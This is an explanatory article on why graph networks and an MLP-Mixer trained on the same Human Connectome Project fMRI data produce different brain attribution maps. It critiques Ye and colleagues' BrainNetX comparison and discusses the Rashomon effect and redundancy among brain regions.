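# Why different model architectures highlight different brain regions in the same fMRI data

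## From a brain scan to a map of important regions

Brain decoding means predicting a person's task, mental state or diagnosis from a recording of brain activity. Researchers often train neural networks to do this, and once a network predicts well, they usually want to know which parts of the brain it relied on. Attribution methods score every brain region by its influence on the network's output, and researchers publish the scores as a coloured attribution map. The map depends on the network as well as the brain, so two networks of different design can learn from the same recordings, reach nearly the same accuracy and still produce maps that highlight different regions. Researchers have to work out why the maps differ before they can treat a highlighted region as a finding about the brain.

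### From the scanner to a prediction

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Every second or so, the scanner takes a three-dimensional picture of the brain, made up of small cubes called voxels. *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2021) describes a typical dataset as having a few hundred pictures for each of tens to hundreds of people, with several hundred thousand voxels in every picture. Because there are so many voxels and so few people, many researchers shrink the data before training a model.

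Researchers use an atlas to divide the brain into N regions, then average the signal of all voxels in each region to get one time series per region. Glasser and colleagues made one well-known atlas from the group average of 210 healthy young adults. It has 180 areas in each hemisphere, with borders where cortical thickness, myelin content, connectivity or functional specificity changes sharply. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, 97 of the 180 areas were new, so the regions highlighted with this atlas are one group's proposal for how to divide the cortex.

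Ye, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable fMRI-based Brain Decoding via Spatial Temporal-pyramid Graph Convolutional Network*, used this atlas on scans from the Human Connectome Project, a public dataset of about 1,200 people. Most of them performed 23 tasks in the scanner. In one task, they watched a series of faces and judged whether each matched the face shown two steps earlier. The scanner took a picture every 0.72 seconds, and the longest segments had 15 time points, or roughly 11 seconds. Each of these segments is a matrix of N = 360 regions by T = 15 time points, or 5,400 numbers, labeled with its task.

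A classifier takes this matrix, returns a probability for each of the 23 tasks, and predicts the task with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its predictions fit the labels, and researchers then measure accuracy on scans held out of training. Random guessing among 23 equally common tasks would be right about 4% of the time.

The time series also yield functional connectivity, the correlation between the signals of two regions. Ye and colleagues computed it from separate scans of people at rest, averaged it across people, and built a graph in which each region is a node linked to the five regions it correlated with most.

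A graph network uses these links directly. *fMRI Brain Decoding and Its Applications in Brain–Computer Interface* describes its two inputs: a matrix with the features of every region, and an N by N matrix that records which regions are linked. Each layer mixes a region's signal with those of its neighbours in the graph. After two layers, a region's features also include information from its neighbours' neighbours.

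The MLP-Mixer does not use a graph. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) designed it in *MLP-Mixer* to test whether an image classifier could work without the usual convolution and attention. The model cuts an image into patches and arranges them in a table, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. It then alternates between dense layers that mix information across patches and dense layers that mix it across features, so any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. For fMRI, researchers give the model a table made from the brain regions' time series.

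### A score for each region

After training, the classifier is a fixed function f, where f(x) is the probability it assigns to the face-memory task for scan x. The signal of region i is x_i. With 15 time points, each region has 15 values, and an analyst can either score each value and combine the scores or score the whole series as one unit. Most of what follows uses one of four definitions of a region's score.

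The gradient is the simplest, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced its use for maps of image classifiers:

$$r_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that changing region i slightly would change the output a lot. The value is a slope at one point, so it measures sensitivity near this particular scan. It does not show how much the region contributed to the output.

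Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, add up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, often all zeros, to the actual scan:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all regions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output on the scan x and its output on the baseline x′.

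Masking compares the output with the region and the output without it:

$$r_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here the second term is the output on the same scan with region i's signal replaced, usually with zeros.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The players are now the regions, and v(S) is the output one would expect from the network if one knew only the signals of the regions in the set S. Regions join the set one at a time, and region i's score is the average change at the moment it joins, over every possible order R:

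$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\big]$$

where S^R holds the regions that joined before i. With 360 regions nobody can go through all the orders, so in practice software samples or approximates them. Masking and Shapley values are relatives. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, placed both in a family of 26 methods that simulate the removal of an input. Members of the family differ in how they remove it, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they turn the effects into a score.

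These definitions are closely related when the model is linear. If f(x) is a sum of the regions' signals x_i with weights β_i, the gradient score is |β_i|, integrated gradients give β_i(x_i − x′_i), masking with zeros gives β_i x_i, and the most common kind of Shapley value gives β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the region's average signal. If every region's signal averages zero and the baseline x′ is zero, all the scores except the gradient are identical. Deep networks are not linear, so the methods give different scores for them.

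All four scores describe one prediction on one scan. A published brain map is normally an average over many scans, and often over several training runs.

### Three questions behind one map

Three questions require different evidence: what the network uses, what information the data contain about the task, and what the brain does during the task. A finished map can seem to answer all three.

The question of what the network uses concerns only f, so a researcher can check an answer without any neuroscience. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) replaced growing numbers of the highest-scoring voxels with zeros and recorded when the network's accuracy fell to chance. A map is more faithful to the network if accuracy falls after fewer voxels are replaced. They recommended one group of attribution methods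 for researchers who want to understand the network's decisions, and another for those who use the network only as a tool to study how mental states relate to brain activity.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, gave this split its usual name. They started from an ambiguity in the Shapley value. To compute v(S), one has to decide what values to give the regions, or more generally the features, outside S. The interventional version fills them in while ignoring their correlations with the features in S. The observational version fills them in with what one would expect given S. The two can disagree sharply. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Under the interventional version, body mass index gets a score of zero,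 as it must if the score describes the model. Under the observational version, it gets a nonzero score because it correlates with features that the model does use.

Critics object that the observational version assigns importance to features the model ignores, and that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible combinations of values. Chen and colleagues argued that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In their test on real loan data, changing the features ranked highest by interventional scores lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by observational scores. A biologist looking for genes that determine a drug response cares little about any particular model. To test that case, they used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response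 that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did.

The follow-up to the gene experiment matters more for brain maps. Chen and colleagues kept the data and the interventional scores and changed only the model, from the Lasso to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated features. The new ranking contained more of the true genes, so changing the model alone had brought the ranking closer to the truth about the data. The experiments cover only linear models, and the gene test had a known right answer because Chen and colleagues had built it in. The choice between the two versions is also unsettled. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023)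 mentions an ongoing debate, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats it as a controversy.

A map can describe a network accurately and still mislead readers about the data. Suppose that regions A and B always carry the same signal, +1 when a person looks at a face and −1 when the person looks at a house. One network computes f = A and another computes f = B, so both classify every scan correctly. On a face scan, masking gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 in the first network, and the reverse in the second. Anyone who concludes from the first map that B holds no information about faces is wrong, since B alone is enough to classify every scan. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warned about this problem in real decoders, where the fitting procedure may select one of two almost equally informative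 voxels and leave out the other.

Observational Shapley values would give A and B half the credit each for both networks, which describes the data better. They are still scores of f, though. If another region carries information about the task that the network never learned to use, and its signal is independent of the regions the network does use, its observational score is zero too. Observational scores are "true to the data" in the sense that they reflect the correlations among the inputs, but they can miss other information in the data.

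Decoding gives only indirect evidence of what the brain does during the task. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that it reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". If a decoder works on new scans from a region, the region contains the information in a form that the decoder can use. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that saying the region *represents* the information makes the further claim that the signal serves to inform other regions.

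Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, used two small cases to show that a brain region's relevance to a decoder does not establish whether the stimulus affects that region. In the first, a picture drives region 1, and region 2 also drives region 1 but does not respond to the picture. Region 2 still helps the decoder, which can use region 2's activity to correct for its influence on region 1. In the second, the picture drives region 1, which drives region 2. Region 2 now responds to the picture, but it counts as irrelevant because it adds nothing for a decoder that already has region 1. Both cases assume a decoder that finds every statistical dependence in the data, so more scans or better training would not remove the mismatch.

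### Same data, similar accuracy, different maps

Most neuroscientists who publish a brain map care about the network only for what it can show about the brain. But a different network might have given them a different map. When Ye and colleagues trained a graph network and an MLP-Mixer on the same 23 tasks, the two produced different maps even though their accuracies were within three percentage points of each other.

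Two architectures can be equally accurate and still produce different maps, because accuracy only counts correct answers on real scans. Attribution methods measure how steeply the output changes around those scans, or what the network returns when a region's signal is all zeros, and equally accurate networks can differ on both. If two networks computed the same function on all possible inputs, several methods would give them identical maps. Sundararajan and colleagues proved this for gradients and integrated gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists Shapley-based scores as having the same property. Masking has it too, since it needs only the network's outputs.

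Researchers also typically have no true map to compare theirs with, according to *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023) adds that what a network learns depends on its architecture and on the random starting point of its training, and that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate the resulting maps. A researcher with two accurate networks and two different maps therefore has to find out how much of each map is model-dependent, meaning how much of it would change if another network that predicts about as well replaced the one that produced it.

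## A graph network and an MLP-Mixer compared on 23 tasks

Ye and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in 2022 and published it in *Human Brain Mapping* in 2023. Their main aim was to introduce a new graph network, which they compared with six existing models, including the MLP-Mixer. They concluded that the Mixer, despite its accuracy, was unreliable for explaining brain data. Their supplement lists the highlighted areas for every task, so readers can count how often the maps differ and check whether the results support that conclusion.

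### The data and the models

The 23 tasks fall into seven categories, each with scans from between 1,043 and 1,085 people. Eight of the tasks test working memory. According to *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, people in these tasks see pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools, and compare each picture either with the one two steps earlier (2-back) or with a target shown at the start of the block (0-back). Five tasks involve moving the tongue, either hand or either foot. The other five categories are gambling, language, social cognition, relational reasoning and emotion, with two tasks each.

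Ye and colleagues kept the tasks balanced by using one trial per person for each task, and they cut each trial to 15 time points. They then tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and measured its accuracy on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been the test set once.

Their graph network, STpGCN, extends ST-GCN, which other researchers designed to forecast traffic. ST-GCN alternates between combining neighbouring time points within a region and mixing signals between linked regions. STpGCN does the same in three parallel pathways, which cover short, medium and long stretches of time, and merges the results. A plain graph convolutional network (GCN) has no separate step for time. Ye and colleagues included a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, as a simple baseline. They also repeated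 the whole comparison with a coarser atlas of 90 regions.

| Model | Uses the graph | Accuracy, 360 regions (%) | Accuracy, 90 regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STpGCN | yes | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 82.3 ± 1.6 |
| ST-GCN | yes | 90.6 ± 0.6 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | no | 89.8 ± 1.0 | 81.7 ± 1.4 |
| SVM | no | 79.9 ± 1.6 | 57.9 ± 1.8 |
| GCN | yes | 61.4 ± 1.6 | 37.4 ± 1.4 |

The plain GCN came last with both atlases, so using a graph was not enough to make a model accurate. With 360 regions, the Mixer was 2.6 points behind STpGCN and 0.8 points behind ST-GCN. The 0.8-point gap is smaller than the Mixer's variation between folds. ST-GCN is therefore the closer match for the Mixer in accuracy, although Ye and colleagues mainly discuss the maps of STpGCN and the Mixer.

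The graph networks received a resting-state graph that the Mixer did not, which could explain some of the difference between the maps. The Mixer may also have been much less accurate on a few tasks, which its overall accuracy could hide. STpGCN's accuracy ranged from 81% to 96% across the 23 tasks, but Ye and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the Mixer.

### How BrainNetX makes a map

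To compare the models, Ye and colleagues developed an attribution method called BrainNetX. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works for graph networks and the Mixer alike. It is a form of masking, but it masks whole brain networks instead of single regions. (A brain network here is a set of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together, and has nothing to do with neural networks.) For each scan, BrainNetX goes through these steps:

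1. Assign the 360 regions to 17 brain networks from a published atlas.
2. Set the signals of one brain network to zero, leave the rest of the scan alone, and record how far the model's probability for the task drops.
3. Do the reverse: keep only that brain network, set everything else to zero, and record the probability that the model still gives to the task.
4. Normalise the two numbers, so that they are on the same scale, and average them.

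In symbols, the score of brain network q is

$$s_q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus q})\big]} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{f(x_q)}$$

where f(x) is again the model's probability for the task, x∖q is the scan without brain network q, x_q is the scan with only that brain network, and the bars stand for normalisation. A final normalisation puts the finished scores on a common scale.

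One half of the score measures how much the probability of the correct task falls when a network is removed, and the other measures that probability when only that network is kept. Suppose a model gives the correct task a probability of 0.95 on an intact scan. Without the visual network the probability falls to 0.55, and with only the visual network it is 0.12. For the motor network, the figures are 0.85 and 0.60. Removing the visual network has the larger effect, 0.40 against 0.10, because the model cannot easily replace it, but the motor network does better alone. If normalising means dividing by the larger value, the motor network ranks slightly higher, with a score of (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.63 against (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60 for the visual network.

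The formula printed in the paper has a bracket in a different place and, read literally, gives masking twice the weight of keeping. In the example, that would put the visual network first, with 0.55 against 0.38. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's text describes the weights as two shares that add up to one and sets each to one half. *Spatial Temporal-pyramid Graph Convolutional Networks for Interpretable fMRI-based Brain Decoding* (Ye, 2022), a set of slides by the first author, also has the weights in that form.

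All regions in a brain network share one score, so a map of one task can contain at most 17 different values, even though the pictures show 360 regions. The scoring also favors larger networks, because masking them removes more of the scan. Setting signals to zero can cause further problems, because the models weren't trained on such scans.

### Where the maps agree

The examples below come from the supplement, which lists a few key areas for each task and model. Each area, such as "Premotor" or "Early Visual", covers several of the 360 regions.

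| Task | STpGCN | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Tongue movement | insular and frontal opercular, posterior opercular, early auditory | same list |
| Left-hand movement | premotor, somatosensory and motor, paracentral and mid-cingulate | same list |
| Right-hand movement | same as for the left hand | ventral stream visual, MT+ and neighbouring visual areas, early visual |
| 2-back faces | inferior frontal, superior parietal, dorsolateral prefrontal, inferior parietal | same three visual areas as for the right hand |
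| Gambling, win | same as for 2-back faces | same three visual areas |
| Social, random interaction | superior parietal, dorsal stream visual, MT+ and neighbouring visual areas | same list |

The Mixer's list consists of the same three visual areas for 13 of the 23 tasks: both gambling tasks, both relational tasks, both emotion tasks, six of the eight working-memory conditions and right-hand movement. Across all 23 tasks, the Mixer has five different lists and STpGCN has ten.

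Ye and colleagues say that the two models differ more on higher-order tasks, such as emotion, relational processing, gambling and social cognition, than on low-order tasks such as movement. The lists only partly support this. They match for six tasks, which are tongue, left-hand and left-foot movement, both language tasks, and the social task with random interaction. For the other social task, they differ by one area, the inferior parietal cortex, so the models mostly agree on social cognition. Among the movement tasks, the lists for the right hand share no areas, and those for the right foot overlap only partly.

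ST-GCN provides a baseline for how much disagreement is normal, because it is a graph network with similar accuracy and STpGCN contains a version of it. The table below counts tasks by how much two models' lists of areas overlap, ignoring order.

| Pair of models | Same list | Some areas shared | No area shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| STpGCN and MLP-Mixer | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| ST-GCN and MLP-Mixer | 6 | 5 | 12 |
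| STpGCN and ST-GCN | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The two graph networks' lists are more similar to each other than either is to the Mixer's, but they still differ for 15 of the 23 tasks. For right-hand movement, ST-GCN does not highlight the motor areas either. It lists early auditory and opercular areas, which it also lists for tongue movement.

The Mixer differs from the two graph networks mainly in the visual areas. It lists both early visual and ventral stream visual areas for 13 tasks, while neither graph network lists either for any task. The other lists in the supplement also tend to repeat the same groups of areas, in all three models. For example, insular, opercular and early auditory areas appear together for tongue movement and for both language tasks. This would be expected if each group is the top-scoring brain network out of 17, and one network covers both auditory cortex and the part of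 motor cortex that controls the tongue. If so, the 13 repeated lists amount to one finding, that the visual network ranked first in the Mixer 13 times.

Lists of top areas can also make a small difference look large. Two models might give the visual and frontal networks nearly equal scores but rank them in opposite order, and their lists would have no areas in common. A correlation over all 17 scores would show whether this happened, but Ye and colleagues did not report one for STpGCN and the Mixer. They averaged each model's maps over the ten folds and did not report how much the ten maps varied, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would also appear between two training runs of the same model.

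Some of the highlighted areas make sense given what people did in the scanner. *Network connectivity predicts language processing in healthy adults* reports that people listened to short stories in the language task, which fits with all three models highlighting early auditory areas. The visual areas highlighted for right-hand movement may not be a mistake either. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* reports that people in the motor task saw a three-second cue before each block telling them which part of the body to move. If the cues looked different, visual areas could have carried some information about the movement. That still would not explain why the Mixer's list has motor areas for the left hand and visual areas for the right. The brain is unlikely to handle the two hands so differently, so the difference probably reflects something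 about the trained Mixer.

### Neurosynth as a reference

Ye and colleagues had no true map for any of the tasks, so they compared their maps with Neurosynth, an online tool that automatically summarises published fMRI studies. It extracts the brain coordinates where papers report activity and the terms they use often. In December 2022 it held 1,334 terms and 507,891 coordinates from 14,371 studies, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*.

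For a term such as "working memory", Neurosynth compares studies that use the term with studies that do not. According to *The rediscovered motor-related area 55b emerges as a core hub*, a positive value at a voxel means that studies with the term are more likely than other studies to report activity there. The map therefore reflects what researchers have published about a topic and does not measure how strong the activity was.

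Ye and colleagues used the absolute values of Neurosynth's scores as importance scores because they took positive values to mean activation and negative ones deactivation. This reading is doubtful because, as *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* notes, Neurosynth does not distinguish areas that become more active from areas that become less active. A negative value means only that studies with the term report a location less often than other studies do. Without the sign, a region that working-memory papers rarely mention can rank as high as one they mention often.

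The average correlation with Neurosynth was 33.0% for Ye and colleagues' STpGCN, 31.7% for ST-GCN and 27.1% for the plain GCN. Each model's spread was close to 30 points, much larger than the differences between the models. The GCN classified 31 percentage points fewer scans correctly than STpGCN, yet its maps resembled Neurosynth almost as much. By mean squared error, ST-GCN came closer to Neurosynth than STpGCN did. These results give little reason to prefer one graph network's maps over another's. Ye and colleagues did not include the Mixer in this comparison.

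Neurosynth also provided only one map per category, so all eight working-memory conditions share the same reference. That reference cannot be used to check whether a model is right to highlight different regions for faces and tools.

### Testing the regions with a separate classifier

Ye and colleagues judged the Mixer mainly by another test. They reasoned that if the highlighted regions matter for a task, a simple classifier should be able to recognise the task from those regions alone. They tested this on the eight working-memory conditions, using an SVM as the classifier.

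For each model and every K from 1 to 10, they pooled the K highest-ranked regions of every condition. They set all other regions to zero and trained the SVM to tell the eight conditions apart. For Neurosynth, they used the top regions for the term "working memory". They excluded the primary visual area throughout to keep the SVM from relying on the response to the pictures instead of activity related to the cognitive task.

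The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Random guessing would score around 12.5%.

| Source of the regions | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 30.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 42.8 |
| Neurosynth | 41.1 | 46.4 | 51.7 | 58.4 |
| ST-GCN | 41.9 | 52.7 | 56.8 | 64.5 |
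| STpGCN | 46.4 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 65.5 |

At every K, the Mixer's regions did significantly worse than Neurosynth's, and STpGCN's did significantly better. ST-GCN's regions did better than Neurosynth's from K = 3 onwards. The supplement gives 64.8 instead of 65.5 for STpGCN at K = 10, which does not change the order. Ye and colleagues concluded that the Mixer "cannot serve as a reliable model" for explaining brain decoding, because the SVM could not use its regions well.

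They attributed STpGCN's better result to its pyramid of time scales and to BrainNetX. But they used BrainNetX for both models, so it cannot explain an advantage over the Mixer. The pyramid may have helped when K was small, but ST-GCN has no pyramid and was only one point behind at K = 10.

The comparison also used unequal numbers of regions. Neurosynth always supplied exactly 8 × K regions, which is 8 at K = 1 and 80 at K = 10. The other models supplied at most that many, because a region that ranked highly for several conditions counted only once. The Mixer has only three different lists for the eight conditions, with six conditions sharing the same list, while STpGCN has seven different lists. Ye and colleagues did not report how many regions each pool contained, but the Mixer's pool was probably the smallest. If conditions with the same list also had the same top region, the SVM would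 have received three regions from the Mixer at K = 1, up to seven from STpGCN and eight from Neurosynth. It is also unclear which regions these were, because BrainNetX gives every region in a brain network the same score, and Ye and colleagues do not explain how to pick the best region within a network.

A smaller pool cannot explain the whole gap, though. At K = 10, the Mixer's pool must have held at least ten regions, or eight if excluding primary visual cortex removed one on each side of the brain. STpGCN's pool at K = 1 held at most eight, yet the SVM did slightly better with it, at 46.4 against 42.8. So the Mixer's regions together seem to have contained less information that the SVM could use. This may be because neighbouring visual regions carry much the same signal, so adding more of them would help little.

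The idea that visual areas are the wrong answer for these tasks is less convincing. The eight conditions combine four types of picture with two levels of memory demand. A classifier that identified only the memory demand, even perfectly, would be right 25% of the time, and one that identified only the type of picture would be right 50% of the time. With STpGCN's regions, the SVM reached an accuracy of 46.8% at K = 1 and 64.7% at K = 10. Both are well above 25%, so it must have learned a good deal about the pictures. Excluding the primary visual area did not turn this into a test of memory-related activity, and it may have put the Mixer, whose maps are mostly visual, at a disadvantage.

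Visual areas are known to respond to these pictures. *Selective activations and functional connectivities to the sight of faces* used the same working-memory scans and reports selective responses to faces, scenes, body parts and tools in visual as well as non-visual regions. Ye and colleagues treated such responses as a point in STpGCN's favour elsewhere in their study. When they trained it to recognise just the four types of picture, it was right 87.8% of the time, and they pointed out that its maps for bodies and faces highlighted two visual areas, the extrastriate body area and the fusiform face area. (Their supplement does not quite bear this out. Its lists for bodies and faces are identical and contain only frontal and parietal areas.)

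The SVM also had to separate eight conditions, whereas the models that produced the maps had learned to distinguish 23 tasks. Visual areas could help the Mixer distinguish tasks with pictures from language tasks, in which people mostly listen. But detecting that people are looking at pictures doesn't help separate 2-back faces from 2-back places, because both use pictures. The Mixer's map may therefore describe fairly well how it solved the 23-task problem and still do badly on the eight-condition test. This is a conjecture, but Ye and colleagues could have checked it by training all the models on the eight conditions before producing the maps.

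Two things favour STpGCN in the comparison with Neurosynth, though not in the comparison with the Mixer. First, a map for "working memory" in general need not favour regions that separate faces from tools, whereas STpGCN's regions came from models trained on the same people's scans. Second, the STpGCN maps were averages over all ten folds, so scans that later tested the SVM had probably helped to select the regions. Ye and colleagues also stopped the SVM after 64 rounds of optimisation. If it had not converged by then, all the scores are too low, and not necessarily by the same amount.

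Most importantly, the test measures whether an SVM can use certain regions, not whether the Mixer used them. Masking the Mixer's top regions, as Thomas and colleagues did with their networks, would have tested that directly, but Ye and colleagues did not report such a test. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that BrainNetX, applied to the Mixer, was a poor way to choose regions for an SVM on these eight conditions. It doesn't establish whether the Mixer's maps accurately show which regions the Mixer used, or whether the visual areas carry real information about the 23 tasks.

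### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the same models, data and attribution method. Ding, Dan and colleagues came closest in *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2024). They trained 13 kinds of model, including a GCN and an MLP-Mixer, on scans from the Human Connectome Project, with the same 360-region atlas. When they trained the models on each person's first scan and tested them on the second, the Mixer classified the seven task categories with 96.5% accuracy and the GCN with 84.7%. On the eight working-memory conditions, the Mixer reached 54.4% and the GCN 26.8%.

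Ding and colleagues then mapped the 40 most important regions for ten of the models, and the maps differed. The GCN's map included most of the motor regions, while GIN, another graph network, highlighted more language regions. Among the models that work directly on time series, a Transformer highlighted more motor regions and a convolutional network more language regions. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the graph networks received correlations between regions while the Mixer and the other time-series models received the signals themselves, and because the models' accuracy varied widely. The written discussion of the maps does not cover the Mixer.

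Ding and colleagues also used a different attribution method. They fitted a logistic regression from the features in each model's last layer to the task labels and used the regression weights as region scores. This works only if each feature still corresponds to one region after passing through the whole model. They suspected that the layers often scramble this correspondence, and gave this as a reason why the maps looked scattered and did not fully match established neuroscience.

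Other studies share parts of this design. *An Adaptively Weighted Averaging Method for Regional Time Series Extraction* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used the same 23 tasks and segments of 15 time points, but computed Shapley values for only one architecture. *BrainMAP* (2024) compared four models' top regions for the motor task with regions chosen by experts. None of the four was an MLP-Mixer. The paper's own new model matched the experts' regions best, but two of the models were given one attribution method and the other two a different one, so the ranking may partly reflect the difference in methods.

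*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* found much more agreement when it trained two fully connected networks and two graph networks to predict autism diagnoses from functional and structural scans. It applied SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the input, and described the maps as largely consistent. All four models highlighted structural features of the ventricles and functional features of the temporal cortex, although the ranking of individual regions varied. Fully connected and graph networks therefore sometimes agree, at least when researchers compare their maps by broad area.

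The original comparison would be fairly easy to rerun. The public code, ncclab-sustech's *STpGCN*, can train both the graph networks and the MLP-Mixer, and it includes BrainNetX under its earlier name, NeurocircuitX. Training each model from several random seeds would show whether the Mixer consistently highlights visual areas, and masking those areas would show whether its accuracy depends on them.

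## What the data leave open: redundant regions and noise-cancelling regions

Some of the disagreement between the graph network and the MLP-Mixer may come from the scans themselves. Several brain regions often carry the same information, so networks can reach the same accuracy using different sets of regions. A network can also gain accuracy from a region that carries no information about the task, if that region's signal helps cancel noise in another region's signal.

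### Two regions with the same signal

Regions A and B, which always carried the same signal in the earlier example, allow many more models than the two described there. If s is the shared signal and also the target, a linear model computes

$$f = w_A A + w_B B = (w_A + w_B)\,s$$

and predicts perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 1. The earlier networks had weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (0.5, 0.5) or even (3, −2) would work equally well, and each pair gives a different gradient map. More scans would not help to choose between them as long as A and B stay identical, because all these models return the same output on every scan.

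The model's final weights depend on the details of training. In ordinary gradient descent, both weights get the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a run with another seed ends somewhere else. A ridge penalty, which adds up the squared weights, favours (0.5, 0.5). A Lasso penalty adds up their absolute values, which total 1 for every split without negative weights, so it doesn't favour any of those splits over the others. A graph layer that mixes A with B before the model weights them would also change the outcome.

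Real regions are never exact copies of each other, but they can still be redundant. Suppose ten regions each carry the same signal s plus independent noise, and any two of them correlate at 0.9. The best linear model with all ten regions explains 98.9% of the variance in s, and the best model with any five explains 97.8%. Two models could therefore use five different regions each and both come within about one percentage point of the best possible result.

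### The Rashomon effect

Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman's main example was a regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

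The effect also occurs in neural networks. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random initial weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), the effect means that researchers can't determine which of the equally good models generated the data.

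Later researchers gave the collection of good models a name, the Rashomon set. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as

$$R(F, f^*, \epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's loss, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is how much extra loss one is willing to accept. Someone has to choose both F and ε. In the 23-task comparison, if L is the error rate and F contains just the tested models, the Mixer belongs to the Rashomon set once ε reaches 2.6 percentage points, its gap to STpGCN.

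Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example with four kinds of model. They simulated 1,000 observations of three inputs that all correlate with each other at 0.9, and computed the target as

$$y = \sin\big((3x_1 + x_2)/5\big) + \text{noise}$$

The third input, x₃, is not in the formula. On separate test data, each of the four models explained 72.9% of the variance, with a typical error of 0.354. To see how each model used an input, Biecek and colleagues varied that input and averaged the model's output over the values of the other two.

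| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | strongest | less than a third of x₁ | small, negative, not significant |
| Decision tree | the only input used | not used | not used |
| Random forest | strongest | about half of x₁ | about half of x₁ |
| Neural network | as strong as x₂ | as strong as x₁ | used, with an effect that changes direction |

Although the true relationship is a curve, the linear model comes closest to the formula, which gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂. The forest gives x₃ half the strength it gives x₁, because each tree uses a random selection of inputs and x₃ is a good substitute when x₁ is missing.

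This example proves that such models exist, but it can't show how common they are. Biecek and colleagues designed the data to suit all four models and controlled the random seeds and settings until the scores matched to the third decimal place.

They also showed that equally good models can differ even when no inputs are correlated. With a single input between −1 and 1, they fitted a straight line and a step that jumps at zero, and both had exactly the same mean squared error. The line's slope is about 1.27 everywhere, while the step's slope is zero except at the jump. The input would therefore look important in the line and irrelevant in the step under a gradient score.

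### How much redundancy brain data contain

In *On Feature Relevance in Image-based Prediction Models*, Konukoglu, Ganz and colleagues tested for redundancy in structural MRI. They trained a decision forest, removed the features it relied on most, retrained it on the rest, and repeated this until it predicted no better than chance. They did the same with a linear model that keeps few features. On artificial images with one small relevant patch, both models fell to chance after a few rounds, as expected.

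The results from real brains were very different. When predicting the age of healthy people from 15,613 brightness values, the forest stayed better than chance until 96% of the values were removed, and the linear model until 83% were. When telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by the thickness of their cortex, the forest stayed better than chance until 66% were removed, and the linear model until 75% were. The models became less accurate as features were removed, so the remaining features were informative but could not fully replace the missing ones.

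The best evidence from functional connectivity comes from a more recent paper, *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* (2026). Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues used four datasets with 12,200 children, adolescents and young adults to predict 13 outcomes, including age, sex, cognitive abilities and psychiatric scores. They wanted to know what researchers lose by the common practice of keeping only the connections that correlate most strongly with an outcome.

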